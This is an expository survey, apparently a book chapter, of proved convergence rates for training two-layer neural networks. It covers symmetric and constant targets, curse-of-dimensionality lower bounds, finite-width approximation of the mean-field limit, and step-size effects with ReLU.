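With infinitely many neurons, symmetry can restore the exponential rate. Hajjar and Chizat (2022), in *On the symmetries in the dynamics of wide two-layer neural networks*, consider odd targets, for which f*(−x) = −f*(x), with inputs uniform on the sphere and a network without biases. At initialization, |a| = |w|, the output weights a are symmetric around zero, and the independent input weights w have no preferred direction. Every neuron (a, w) then has a counterpart (−a, −w), and gradient flow preserves this symmetry. Their outputs sum to a·(w·x), which is linear in x, so the network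 computes a linear function q·x throughout training.

The vector q follows

dq/dt = −H∇Q(q), where H = ¼ ∫ (wwᵀ + a²I) dπ

and Q(q) is the population risk of q·x. H changes as the neurons move, so this is not ordinary gradient flow for a linear model. Hajjar and Chizat prove that its smallest eigenvalue stays above a positive number. Since Q is strongly convex, the excess over the best linear predictor eventually decays exponentially. The error itself reaches zero only if the target is linear, which the earlier example cos³θ is not.

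The neurons can differ here without slowing training, because each symmetric pair already computes a linear function. The theorem does not cover finite networks with independent random weights, where the symmetry is only approximate. Hajjar and Chizat also study a target that is not odd, the length of the projection of x onto a subspace. They reduce training to an equation for the angle between the neurons and the subspace, but they observe the neurons converging to the subspace only in simulations and prove no rate.

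### Constant targets

For a constant target α, Cheridito, Jentzen and colleagues (2021), in *A proof of convergence for gradient descent*, need no condition on the width or the initial weights. The inputs are uniform on [0, 1], and the network has an additional trainable constant c₀ in its output. Their proof uses

V = (sum of the squares of all parameters) + (c₀ − 2α)².

Let r = f − α be the residual, and let g = f − c₀ be the part of the output that comes from the neurons. Under gradient flow, the squared output weights change at the total rate −2E[r·g], and so do the squared input weights and biases. The terms with c₀ contribute −4E[r·(c₀ − α)]. Adding everything up gives

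dV/dt = −4E[r²] = −8L.

V is never negative and L never rises, so the argument that Lin and Rigollet used with the entropy gives

L(t) ≤ V(0)/(8t).

V also keeps the weights bounded. Cheridito and colleagues extend the convergence result to gradient descent with a small enough constant step size.

The true decay can be much faster than this bound. If every neuron starts inactive, only c₀ moves, and the loss falls like e^(−2t). The proof depends on α being a constant that c₀ can match. The paper presents it as a first step toward handling linear and then piecewise linear targets.

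### The cases side by side

| Target | Data | Width | Initial weights | Proved rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ReLU neuron | Gaussian, population risk | 1 | random | exponential |
| One ReLU neuron | Gaussian, population risk | 2 or more, output weights all 1 | random, extremely small | exactly t^(−3) |
| One ReLU neuron | finite sample within 45° of v | any | very small, \|a\| = \|w\| | exponential |
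| Linear | Gaussian sample of order d | exactly 2 | small, output weights of opposite sign | exponential |
| Odd | uniform on the sphere, population risk | infinite | symmetric, \|a\| = \|w\| | exponential, to the best linear predictor |
| Constant | uniform on [0, 1], population risk | any | any | at most of order 1/t |

The first two rows differ mainly in width, and the extra neurons change the decay from exponential to a power law. More generally, the rate depends on how well the width matches the target. Surplus neurons slow the final phase when they can differ from one another in ways that barely affect the loss. They don't slow it when the data or a symmetry ensures that these differences have no effect on the loss, as in the third and fifth rows.

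Extra neurons can also speed up the beginning of training. *Understanding How Over-Parametrization Leads to Acceleration* (2020) compares networks of 1, 3 and 10 neurons trained to learn a single neuron, with the square function as the activation instead of ReLU. At every width, the loss hardly moved at first and then fell exponentially. The slow first stage was shorter for wider networks, even when each width used its own best step size.

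## Lower bounds on training time in high dimension

The targets with known rates have a special form, such as a single neuron, a linear function or a population of neurons with a smooth density. No comparable rate can hold for all targets. *Can Shallow Neural Networks Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (Wojtowytsch and Weinan E, 2020) proves that for some continuous targets in d dimensions, mean-field training cannot reduce the population risk faster than about t^(−4/(d−2)). This exponent is close to zero when d is large.

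### One target that is slow at every width

The inputs are uniform on the unit cube [0, 1]^d. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its values at two points never differ by more than the distance between the points. According to the theorem, there is a 1-Lipschitz target with values between −1 and 1 for which the population risk R satisfies

lim sup t^γ R(t) = ∞ for every γ > 4/(d−2).

The lower bound holds for the same target function at every network width, including infinite width. It holds whether gradient flow minimises the population risk or the training error on a random sample of any size. The activation can be ReLU or any other Lipschitz function.

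The limit superior means that for any constant C, R(t) exceeds C·t^(−γ) at arbitrarily late times. No guarantee of the form R(t) ≤ C·t^(−γ) can therefore hold for all t, though the risk may still be far below t^(−γ) for long periods. If training minimises the population risk, the risk never rises, so a high value at one time is a lower bound on the risk at all earlier times, but not at later ones.

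The theorem is nearly trivial for a single finite network, because such a network generally cannot represent the target and its risk levels off above zero. The theorem matters because it applies to infinitely wide networks and because the estimates behind it depend on neither the width nor the sample size.

### Small norms, poor approximations

The proof combines a limit on how fast the network can become complicated with a limit on how well simple networks can approximate the target.

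The first limit comes from the second moment N, the average of a² + |w|² + b² over the neurons, which is at most 2N(0) + 2R(0)t at time t. N bounds the Barron norm, the smallest average of |a|(|w|₁ + |b|) with which a network can represent the same function. The sum of the absolute values of the input weights, |w|₁, is at most √d·|w|. Since |a||w| is at most (a² + |w|²)/2, and likewise for |a||b|, the Barron norm is at most (√d + 1)N/2, so it grows at most linearly with time. If the network trains on a sample, the same bounds hold with the initial training error in place of R(0).

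The second limit comes from *Kolmogorov Width Decay and Poor Approximators in Machine Learning* (E and Wojtowytsch, 2020), which compares a function's average over the d-dimensional cube with its average over n points. If the points are chosen well, the same n points work for every function with Barron norm at most M, and the two averages differ by at most a constant times M/√n. For Lipschitz functions, no choice of points does better than order n^(−1/d). For example, the distance from x to the nearest of the n points is 1-Lipschitz and zero at every one of them, but its average over the cube is at least of order n^(−1/d), because n balls whose radius is a small constant times n^(−1/d) cannot fill the cube.

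Suppose a network with Barron norm M stays within D of this distance function everywhere. Comparing the two averages gives, up to constants,

n^(−1/d) ≤ 2D + M/√n.

Now choose n so large that the last term is half the left-hand side, which requires n of order M^(2d/(d−2)). Then D must be at least of order n^(−1/d), or

M^(−2/(d−2)).

This argument bounds the largest error. To bound the mean-square error, E and Wojtowytsch replace each point with a small ball and use the function's average over the ball, because the function's value at a single point does not affect the mean-square error.

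The risk is half the squared distance to the target. Squaring the bound and inserting a norm M of order t gives t^(−4/(d−2)).

So far the hard function depends on M. For any time T fixed in advance, some 1-Lipschitz target still has risk of at least a constant times T^(−4/(d−2)) at time T. To get one target that is hard at infinitely many times, E and Wojtowytsch add up hard functions for different norms, with rapidly shrinking weights. The norms must be extremely far apart to keep the terms from interfering with each other. Apart from constants, the second, third and fourth norms are 16, about 10¹⁶ and about 10²³¹.

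The shrinking weights also weaken the bound at each of these norms. In 42 dimensions, the squared distance at the fourth norm is at least of order M^(−0.8), and the exponent approaches its limit of −0.1 only further along the sequence. E and Wojtowytsch call this a "worst case curse of dimensionality". They leave open whether some target is hard at every large norm and ask for a concrete example.

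Better approximation theory could not improve the exponent much. *Optimal rates of approximation by shallow ReLUᵏ neural networks* (Yang and Zhou, 2023) showed that networks of Barron norm M can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on the unit ball with a maximum error of order M^(−2/(d+1)). *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (2014) had the same rate up to a logarithm. In 42 dimensions, the exponent is 0.047 for the error that networks can achieve and 0.050 for the lower bound on the error for some targets.

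### What the exponent means in 42 dimensions

For d = 42, the exponent 4/(d−2) is 0.1. If the risk were exactly t^(−0.1), it would fall to 0.01 at t = 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰. Halving it further would require multiplying t by 1,024.

These times are extremely sensitive to the constant factor in the risk. If the risk were 0.1·t^(−0.1), it would reach 0.01 at t = 10¹⁰ instead of 10²⁰. The theorem does not give the constant factor, and its proof cannot give a lower bound close to 10²⁰ for a risk as large as 0.01, because a 1-Lipschitz function hardly varies on the unit cube. Its variance is at most 1/π² in any dimension, so the best constant function already has a risk of at most 0.051.

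A slightly more complicated approximation brings the risk below 0.01. We can write the target as a sum of products of cosines cos(πkᵢxᵢ) and keep only the products for which the squares of the whole numbers kᵢ add up to at most 5. The products we drop contribute less than 0.0085 to the risk, and a direct estimate shows that the part we keep has Barron norm below 300,000 for every 1-Lipschitz target bounded by 1. Unless the initial risk is already below 0.01, the growth bound allows a norm of 300,000 after about four million units of time, so the proof cannot rule out reaching a risk of 0.01 by then.

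The figure of 10²⁰ describes the exponent and is not a proved training time, though training may not reach that error in four million units either. The power law can only take effect at smaller errors, where an approximation needs many more cosines.

### When the best weights are infinitely far away

The hard targets are not Barron functions, so no parameter distribution with a finite second moment represents them. The risk can approach zero only if the weights grow without bound.

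Wojtowytsch and E point out that such a problem can be slow even with one variable and a convex loss. Take F(x) = x^(−α) for x > 0, which has no minimum because it keeps falling as x grows. Gradient flow from x = 1 gives

x(t) = (1 + α(α + 2)t)^(1/(α+2)),

so F decays like t^(−α/(α+2)). For α = 0.2 this is t^(−1/11), and F reaches 0.01 only after about 2 × 10²² units of time. There are no local minima or saddle points here. Progress is slow because the slope becomes tiny long before F does.

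The same mechanism strengthens the theorem. The weights can move far only if the risk falls by a large amount, so they can grow only slowly once the risk is small. Suppose R(t) is at most of order t^(−α) for some α below 1. Then √N grows by at most √(T·R(T)) between T and 2T, which is of order T^((1−α)/2). Adding these increases over successive doublings of time shows that N and the Barron norm are both at most of order t^(1−α).

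If networks of norm M cannot bring the risk below order M^(−β), it follows that α ≤ β(1 − α), or

α ≤ β/(1 + β).

For β = 4/(d−2), the right-hand side is 4/(d+2). In 42 dimensions, the exponent drops from 1/10 to 1/11, as in the one-variable example. More generally, the time needed to reach a risk of ε grows by a factor of order 1/ε.

Wojtowytsch and E derive this improvement by also assuming that the risk falls by at most order t^(−(1+α)) in one unit of time and that the target is hard to approximate at every norm. They print the condition α > 1, but their formulas require α < 1. The doubling argument removes the first assumption. The second is unnecessary for a statement about the limit superior, because a bound R(t) ≤ C·t^(−α) at all times would imply good approximations at all large norms. Their theorem therefore holds for every γ > 4/(d+2) when training minimises the population risk.

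If the risk falls like t^(−α) with α > 1, the increases in √N have a finite sum, so the second moment stays bounded and the target must be a Barron function. Gradient flow on the population risk therefore cannot achieve a rate faster than 1/t for any other target. Glasgow and Bruna's guarantee for finite networks requires the integral of √R over all time to be finite. Because R never rises, this implies decay faster than t^(−2), so the guarantee can apply only to Barron functions.

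### Smoother targets

A Lipschitz function can have kinks everywhere, so one might hope that smooth targets are easier. They are, but only up to a point. Na and Yang (2026), in *Curse of Dimensionality in Neural Network Optimization*, extended the theorem to targets with r continuous derivatives, for any whole number r below d/2. The largest possible exponent becomes

4r/(d − 2r),

again in the sense of a limit superior. For r = 1 this is the original result.

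Only the approximation step changes. Na and Yang need a smooth function that vanishes near all n points and still has a large average. They start with a function that is 0 near the points and 1 further away, and smooth it by averaging r times over small balls. The smoothed function rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of about n^(−1/d), so its r-th derivatives are of order n^(r/d). Dividing the function by n^(r/d) keeps these derivatives bounded and gives an average of order n^(−r/d) instead of n^(−1/d). Comparing this average with M/√n then gives a distance of order M^(−2r/(d−2r)).

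In 42 dimensions with r = 2, the exponent is 8/38, or about 0.21. A risk of exactly t^(−0.21) would reach 0.01 after about 3 × 10⁹ units of time, compared with 10²⁰ for r = 1.

| Derivatives r, for d = 42 | Largest possible exponent | Time to reach 0.01 if all constants are 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 10²⁰ |
| 2 | 0.21 | 3 × 10⁹ |
| 3 | 0.33 | 10⁶ |
| 5 | 0.63 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 13 |

With ten derivatives, the bound in the table hardly restricts training. The doubling argument lowers the exponent to 4r/(d + 2r), which is about 0.65 for r = 10 and less than 1 whenever r < d/2.

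For a fixed number of derivatives r, the exponent still tends to zero as the dimension d grows, and with r = 2 it is 0.08 in 100 dimensions. The bound is certain not to apply to a target only if the target's smoothness grows with the dimension. Na and Yang's result implies that some functions with r < d/2 derivatives are not Barron functions, whereas all functions with more than d/2 + 1 are. In 42 dimensions, for example, 23 derivatives guarantee that a function is Barron, but 20 do not. The smooth-density theorem of Chizat, Colombo and colleagues requires even more smoothness, so its faster rates do not conflict with the lower bound.

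The lower bound also no longer applies with the full dimension d when the target depends on only a few linear combinations of the inputs. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* showed that the approximation error then depends on the number of those combinations and not on d. This result does not prove that training finds the relevant combinations quickly.

Na and Yang also treat activations that grow faster than linearly. If the slope on the interval from −x to x is at most of order x^δ, the largest possible exponent is

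(4 + 2δ)r/(d − 2r).

For max(z, 0)², δ is 1, so the exponent for d = 42 and r = 2 rises from 0.21 to 0.32. The restriction is weaker because, with this activation, weights of a given size can produce larger and more varied outputs.

This version covers only finite networks, and the hard target depends on the width. At infinite width, a finite second moment no longer guarantees that the output exists. For example, let a = w = n with probability proportional to 1/n⁴, for n = 1, 2, 3, … The second moment is proportional to the sum of 1/n², which is finite, but with the activation max(z, 0)², the output at x = 1 is proportional to the sum of 1/n, which is infinite.

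Na and Yang list three open problems: finding explicit hard targets, treating other losses such as cross-entropy, and determining whether accelerated forms of gradient descent avoid the slow rates.

### The simulations of 2020

Wojtowytsch and E also compared two explicit targets in simulations. They trained networks of 1,500 neurons with the factor 1/m on 20,000 inputs drawn uniformly from the cube [−1, 1]^d, and estimated the population risk on another 100,000. One target was a Barron function, a multiple of |x − c| − |x + c| for a fixed vector c. Representing it exactly takes infinitely many neurons, with input weights spread evenly over a sphere. The other target, built from the largest coordinates of x − c and −x − c, is Lipschitz but not a Barron function. They scaled both targets to have a mean square of about 1.

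For the Barron target, the risk curves were almost identical across dimensions. The risk fell roughly like t^(−1.5) or faster, and somewhat faster in higher dimensions. For the other target, training slowed noticeably as the dimension grew.

For the Barron target, the risk and the Barron norm both changed rapidly until about t = 7, as neurons that matched the target grew and others shrank. The norm then stayed roughly constant while the neurons changed direction. For the non-Barron target, the norm kept growing slowly, as the theory predicts when the risk falls slowly.

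In a separate experiment with 10,000 samples and a single-neuron target, the risk fell approximately like t^(−2) in all dimensions. Xu and Du later proved a rate of t^(−3) for a single-neuron target, but with Gaussian inputs and fixed output weights. Wojtowytsch and E measured the exponent in their main experiments as −log R / log t, which approaches its limit as slowly as the ratio Xu and Du plotted.

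A second model was trained on the same neuron, with random input weights that stayed fixed. In high dimension, its risk fell much more slowly than that of the first model, whose input weights were trained. To imitate one neuron, a model with fixed input weights has to put very large output weights on the few random neurons that point in nearly the right direction, and such neurons become rarer as the dimension grows.

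These experiments agree with the theory but do not test the exponent 4/(d−2). Nobody has shown that the non-Barron target in the simulations is one of the hard functions that the theorem guarantees exist, and a limit superior cannot be determined from a finite run.

### Large initial weights

The growth bound contains the initial second moment N(0), which is a fixed number if the initial weights come from the same distribution at every width m. In the fixed-kernel regime, the weights are of order m^(1/4) in mean-field notation, so N(0) is of order √m.

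The theorem still holds for each finite m, because N(0) is finite, but the bound takes effect later as m grows. The Barron norm may be of order √m from the start, so the approximation argument only rules out a risk below order m^(−2/(d−2)). The term R(0)t becomes comparable to N(0) at a mean-field time of order √m, which corresponds to order m in the time scale of the fixed-kernel regime. In the infinite-width limit, the argument gives no lower bound at any fixed time.

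The hard targets are still hard to learn with large initial weights, because in the fixed-kernel regime the kernel's small eigenvalues slow training. The guaranteed rate for a target with one derivative is only t^(−2/d). For d = 42, the decay exponent is 0.048, about half the largest exponent the mean-field bound allows.

### Fast fitting and slow learning in the same run

The lower bound concerns the population risk, even when the network trains on a finite sample, so it does not contradict the proofs that the training error decays exponentially.

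In high dimension, almost all of the unit cube is far from any sample point, even when the sample is large. With a million sample points in 42 dimensions, the average distance from a random point in the cube to the nearest sample point is more than 1.1, wherever the sample points are placed. A 1-Lipschitz target can change by as much as this distance, so the sample only weakly constrains its values elsewhere.

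When Wojtowytsch and E reduced the sample to 4,000 points, the results hardly changed in 30 dimensions. In 250 dimensions, with the non-Barron target, the training error fell very quickly while the population risk rose. With a larger sample, the training error tracks the population risk more closely, but the exponential guarantee of the fixed-kernel regime weakens because its rate tends to zero as the sample size n grows.

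## From infinite width to finite networks, samples and steps

Most of the mean-field rates so far describe an infinitely wide network that follows gradient flow on the population risk. A real network has m neurons and trains on a finite sample in discrete steps. Each of these differences causes a small error at first, but training can amplify it.

### Why slow decay seems to need enormous width

If the m neurons start at independent draws from the infinite network's initial distribution, the outputs of the finite and infinite networks initially differ by order 1/m in mean square. To follow this difference during training, we can pair each neuron with a copy that starts at the same place but descends the infinite network's potential. The two networks' potentials differ slightly, so the neuron and its copy drift apart. Once their positions differ, the gradients also differ because they are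 evaluated at different points, which drives the neuron and its copy further apart.

If the slopes differ by at most a constant times the distance, the distance can grow exponentially. Grönwall's inequality then bounds the mean-square difference between the outputs by order e^(Ct)/m for some constant C.

If the risk decays exponentially, the bound requires a width that is only polynomial in 1/ε. With C = 1 and R = e^(−t), the risk reaches ε at t = log(1/ε), so a width of e^t/ε = 1/ε² is enough. With R = t^(−3), it reaches ε at t = ε^(−1/3), so the bound requires a width of exp(ε^(−1/3))/ε. With all other constants set to 1, the widths are as follows.

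| Error ε | Width if R = e^(−t) | Width if R = t^(−3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10⁴ | 10⁴ |
| 0.0001 | 10⁸ | 2 × 10¹³ |
| 0.000001 | 10¹² | 3 × 10⁴⁹ |

Adding noise to the neurons' motion can keep the two networks close at all times. But Glasgow and Bruna point out that the exponential factor then often reappears in the training time.

### A bound that holds at all times

Glasgow and Bruna need no noise. They use the decay of the infinite network's risk itself, through the quantity

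S = ∫ √R(t) dt, integrated over all time.

If S is finite and the network is regular enough, the finite network's output stays close to the infinite network's output at all times.

A neuron and its twin separate quickly only where the potential V curves strongly. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds this curvature by C√R, just as it bounds V itself. Displaced neurons also affect each other through the network's output, but to leading order this only dampens the separation, because the risk is convex in the output. The separation therefore grows at a relative rate of at most C√R, and training amplifies it by a factor of at most e^(CS).

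For example, let R be 1 until t = 1 and t^(−3) afterwards. Then S = 3, and with C = 1 the amplification never exceeds about 20, whereas e^t is about 3 × 10⁴³ at t = 100. If R decays like t^(−c), then √R decays like t^(−c/2), which has a finite integral only for c > 2, so the threshold is t^(−2).

Even without amplification, the separation can keep growing. The m neurons are a random sample, so their potential always differs a little from that of the infinite network, and this difference pushes each neuron away from its twin. Glasgow and Bruna illustrate the effect with a linear equation. In a single direction of weight space it reads

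dX/dt = −hX + √h·δ,

where X is the separation, h is the strength of the damping and δ is of order 1/√m. A separation X changes the output by √h·X. As t grows, X approaches δ/√h, which is 10,000δ for h = 10^(−8), but the change in the output never exceeds δ. The neurons can drift far from their twins in directions that hardly affect the output. The theorem therefore bounds the difference between outputs and not the distance between neurons. Probabilists call this weak propagation of chaos.

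### How the error depends on width

The linear equation leaves out terms of second order in the separation. Glasgow and Bruna control these only up to a time of about (m/d)^(1/6), where d is the input dimension. If the infinite network's risk decays like t^(−c), it has by then fallen to about m^(−c/6) for fixed d. From that time on, they use the fact that the finite network's risk never rises under gradient flow. Both networks stay close to the target, so they also stay close to each other. For c > 2, the mean-square difference between the outputs is at all times at most of order

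m^(−min(1, c/6)),

up to logarithms and factors that depend on d, C and S.

With c = 6 or more, the bound is of order 1/m, which is no worse than the random error in the initial network. With c = 3, it is of order m^(−1/2). When the decay is exactly t^(−2), S is infinite. Glasgow and Bruna still obtain a bound in this case, but its exponent is only 1/(3 + 5C), which is at most 1/8 because their constant C is at least 1.

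The constants are huge. If the risk starts to decay at time B, the bound for c > 2 is

(e^(20C(B + c/(c−2))) · d/m)^(min(c, 6)/6),

apart from logarithms and powers of C. For c = 3 and B = C = 1, the exponential is about 5 × 10³⁴. An error of 10^(−6) then takes about 5 × 10⁴⁶ neurons per input dimension, not far below the 3 × 10⁴⁹ in the table. For an error of 10^(−8), the new bound asks for about 5 × 10⁵⁰ and the old one for about 10²⁰⁹. The theorem greatly improves how the required width grows with accuracy, but it does not give a width that anyone could use.

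In high dimension, the risk often stays nearly constant for a time of order log d before it falls. S is then also of order log d, so e^(CS) is a power of d. If the risk afterwards decays faster than t^(−2), a width polynomial in d/ε is enough to reach error ε. A plateau of length d would make the bound exponential in d.

The theorem also covers finite samples and finite steps. A sample of n observations changes the neurons' velocities by about √(d/n), and a step size of η changes them by order η. These errors enter the final risk bound as (d/n)^(1/4) and √η. For c = 3 and fixed d, an error of ε therefore requires about ε^(−2) neurons, ε^(−4) observations and a step size of ε², and so about ε^(−7/3) steps. For ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 neurons, 100 million observations and 46,000 steps, ignoring constants. The observations may be noisy, and the bound is on the population risk even though the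 network trains on a sample. The bound does not show that the error of a fixed-width network goes to zero.

Glasgow and Bruna show that if S is finite, the neurons of the infinite network travel a finite distance, so the parameter distribution converges to one that represents the target exactly. This also settles, in this setting, the question that Wojtowytsch's theorem leaves open. Decay like t^(−c) with c > 1 is enough for this conclusion.

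### Why the theorem excludes ReLU

The theorem covers networks that average σ(w·x) over their neurons, with fixed output weights and input weights that either stay on the unit sphere or move freely. The initial weights must be bounded, and the data must have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. The activation σ needs several well-behaved derivatives. If the weights move freely and the network trains on a finite sample, σ must also be bounded. The theorem allows a smoothed ReLU for training on the population risk.

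The proof does not cover ReLU, because ReLU's slope jumps at zero. Glasgow and Bruna believe they could adapt the proof to ReLU neurons on the unit sphere. Their method fails if neurons can come arbitrarily close to zero, where the gradient is too unstable.

They also expect the result to hold when training changes the output weights. They argue, without claiming a full proof, that the weights grow at a relative rate of at most C√R, and so by at most a factor of e^(CS).

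Their experiments nevertheless use ReLU, and the main set trains both layers. They test whether S is finite, which is the theorem's main assumption, using a network of 32,768 neurons to approximate infinite width. The targets depend on one input coordinate and vary in smoothness γ. Training uses 1,024 inputs and runs until t = 512.

In two dimensions, the integral of √R kept growing for the roughest target, with γ = 1, and levelled off for γ = 2, 4 and 8. This fits the local theorem of Chizat, Colombo and colleagues, which here gives a decay rate of t^(−(γ+1)) for the risk R. For γ = 1 this is t^(−2), the borderline rate for a finite integral. In 128 dimensions, the integral levelled off for all four targets. In a second set of simulations, with neurons on the ordinary sphere, the risk decayed fast enough for smooth target densities. For a target concentrated on a small set, it still went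 to zero, but too slowly. No finite run can prove that an integral over all time is finite, but these runs suggest that smooth targets often meet the condition.

### Letting the width go to infinity first

The same integral appeared earlier in Chen, Rotskoff and colleagues' *A Dynamical Central Limit Theorem for Shallow Neural Networks* (2020). They multiply the mean-square difference between the finite and infinite networks by m, let m go to infinity at a fixed time, and only then let the time grow.

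*A Dynamical Central Limit Theorem for Shallow Neural Networks* compares the finite network's error with the resampling error, which is the error of a network made of m fresh random draws from the trained infinite network. According to its theorem, if the infinite network converges to an exact fit of the sample and the integral of the square root of its training error is finite, the rescaled difference between the finite and infinite networks, averaged over a long time, is no larger than the rescaled resampling error. If the output weights are trained too, this average goes to zero. A later version of the paper acknowledges an error in the earlier statement of this theorem. Glasgow and Bruna give the theorem's condition as decay of order t^(−4).

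The order of the limits in width and time matters. Suppose the mean-square difference were 1/m + e^t/m². At every fixed time, m times this difference tends to 1 as m grows, but at any fixed width the difference grows exponentially with time. Chen and colleagues' limit removes the second-order terms, whereas Glasgow and Bruna have to bound them, so they need decay like t^(−6) to get an error of order 1/m.

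Chen and colleagues trained networks of m = 128 to 2,048 neurons on a two-neuron target. The mean-square fluctuation between runs stayed proportional to 1/m and tended to shrink over time. Their theory requires the network's output to be twice differentiable in the weights, which excludes ReLU.

### When ReLU gradient flow exists

For ReLU networks, gradient flow can have more than one solution from the same starting point. Take a single neuron with output max(w, 0) at the input x = 1 and target value 1. The flow is dw/dt = 1 − w for w > 0 and dw/dt = 0 for w ≤ 0. If w starts at 0, it can stay there forever, or it can stay there until any time t₀ and then follow w = 1 − e^(−(t−t₀)). All these paths satisfy the equation in its integrated form.

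Averaging over a continuous input distribution removes most of this ambiguity, because a small movement of the neuron then switches it on or off for only a small share of the inputs. In *Existence, uniqueness, and convergence rates for gradient flows in the training of artificial neural networks with ReLU activation*, Eberle, Jentzen and colleagues (2021) proved that if the inputs have a bounded density, a solution exists from every starting point. The solution is unique within a suitable class, a restriction needed because a neuron with w = 0 and b = 0 has no well-defined active half-space. Wojtowytsch's condition |a| ≤ |(w, b)| addresses the same problem.

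Eberle and colleagues also proved a rate for finite networks when the target and the input density are piecewise polynomial. Every solution whose weights do not diverge converges to a critical point, and the gap between its risk and the risk at that point shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, up to a constant. The risk at the critical point may be well above zero.

### What finite steps change

Gradient descent, unlike gradient flow, can overshoot the target, and with ReLU this may stop training permanently. For example, let the same neuron have target value 0.1, and start at w = 1 with step size 1.5. The first step moves w to 1 − 1.5 × 0.9 = −0.35. The neuron is now inactive, so its gradient is zero and the error stays at 0.005. If the neuron were linear, the same step size would lead to convergence, since each step would multiply the difference between w and the target by −½. Gradient flow on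 the ReLU neuron also converges to 0.1. The finite-step proofs for ReLU described earlier, for large initial weights, constant targets and single-neuron targets, all require small steps.

Mu and Klabjan (2026), in *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness*, proved a bound for networks of any width and depth, with any data and any initial weights. For a network with q layers, the smallest squared gradient of the training error over the first T steps is at most of order

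T^(−1/q).

This does not bound the training error itself, which can still be large where the gradient is small.

The proof adapts the step size to the weights. In a two-layer network with weight norm |W|, the gradient can change faster when the weights are large, so Mu and Klabjan choose

η = 1 / (ρ(1 + √L)(1 + |W| + |W|²)),

where ρ is a constant. Each step then lowers the training error L by at least η|∇L|²/4, so the sum of η|∇L|² over all steps is bounded. This limits |W|² to order √T, which keeps the step size above order 1/√T. The step sizes therefore add up to at least order √T, and some squared gradient must be at most of order 1/√T. If the weights stay bounded, a constant step size works and the bound improves to 1/T.

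The prescribed steps are tiny. For squared error, inputs with entries of at most 1, a width of 1,000 and an activation such as tanh, ρ is about 8 million, so η is at most about 10^(−7). In their experiments on CIFAR-10, Mu and Klabjan replaced the constants with a tuned number, and networks trained faster and more steadily with their adaptive steps than with comparable constant ones. In one two-layer network, the loss levelled off above that of deeper networks while the weights kept growing for 1,000 passes through the data. They interpret this as an approach to a stationary point at infinity, which is consistent with their theorem even though the network does not fit the data well.

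Turning the bound into a rate for the error would require a Łojasiewicz-type inequality. If |∇L|² ≥ c·L^(4/3) held throughout training, the two-layer bound would give an error of order T^(−3/8).

Mu and Klabjan exclude ReLU because they need an activation whose slope changes at most in proportion to the change in its input. They use GELU in their experiments because it is similar to ReLU, and they write that gradient descent on ReLU networks remains "largely unexplained".

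### Which proved rates are fast enough

Several of the rates in earlier sections are faster than t^(−2).

| Setting | Proved decay of the population risk | Faster than t^(−2)? |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite width, start near a target with a smooth, positive density of neurons | power of t with exponent above 2 | yes |
| Infinite width, symmetric start, linear target | exponential | yes |
| Two or more neurons, single-neuron target | t^(−3) | yes |
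| Infinite width, only directions trained, uniform target | at most of order 1/t | not proved |
| Any width, constant target | at most of order 1/t | not proved |
| Infinite width, target that is not a Barron function | no guarantee faster than 1/t possible | no |

All of the fast rates are for ReLU, so none of them can be used directly in Glasgow and Bruna's theorem. The t^(−3) result already applies to finite networks, so it does not need to be transferred to them. It gives no rate at infinite width, because its upper bound grows like m⁴.

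The rate near a smooth density looks like the most promising candidate. In ten dimensions, with the fewest derivatives allowed, this rate is t^(−2.2). If the theorem extended to this case, the error would fall like m^(−0.37), and halving it would take about 6.6 times as many neurons. The mass of each neuron in this setting also changes at a relative rate of at most a constant times √R, so if S is finite, the mass stays within a constant factor of its initial value and the neuron cannot come close to zero. This removes the obstacle that Glasgow and Bruna name, although a proof would still have to handle the ReLU's kink and the training of the output weights.

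Training only the directions of the neurons keeps them on the unit sphere, where Glasgow and Bruna expect their method to work for ReLU. However, the proved rate of 1/t is too slow there.

In many practical problems, the error may also decay too slowly. Glasgow and Bruna note that empirical scaling laws often show decay slower than t^(−2), and the error for the Barron target also decayed more slowly than this in some of Wojtowytsch and E's simulations. For such rates, no one has shown whether a network of moderate width must follow the infinite one at all times.
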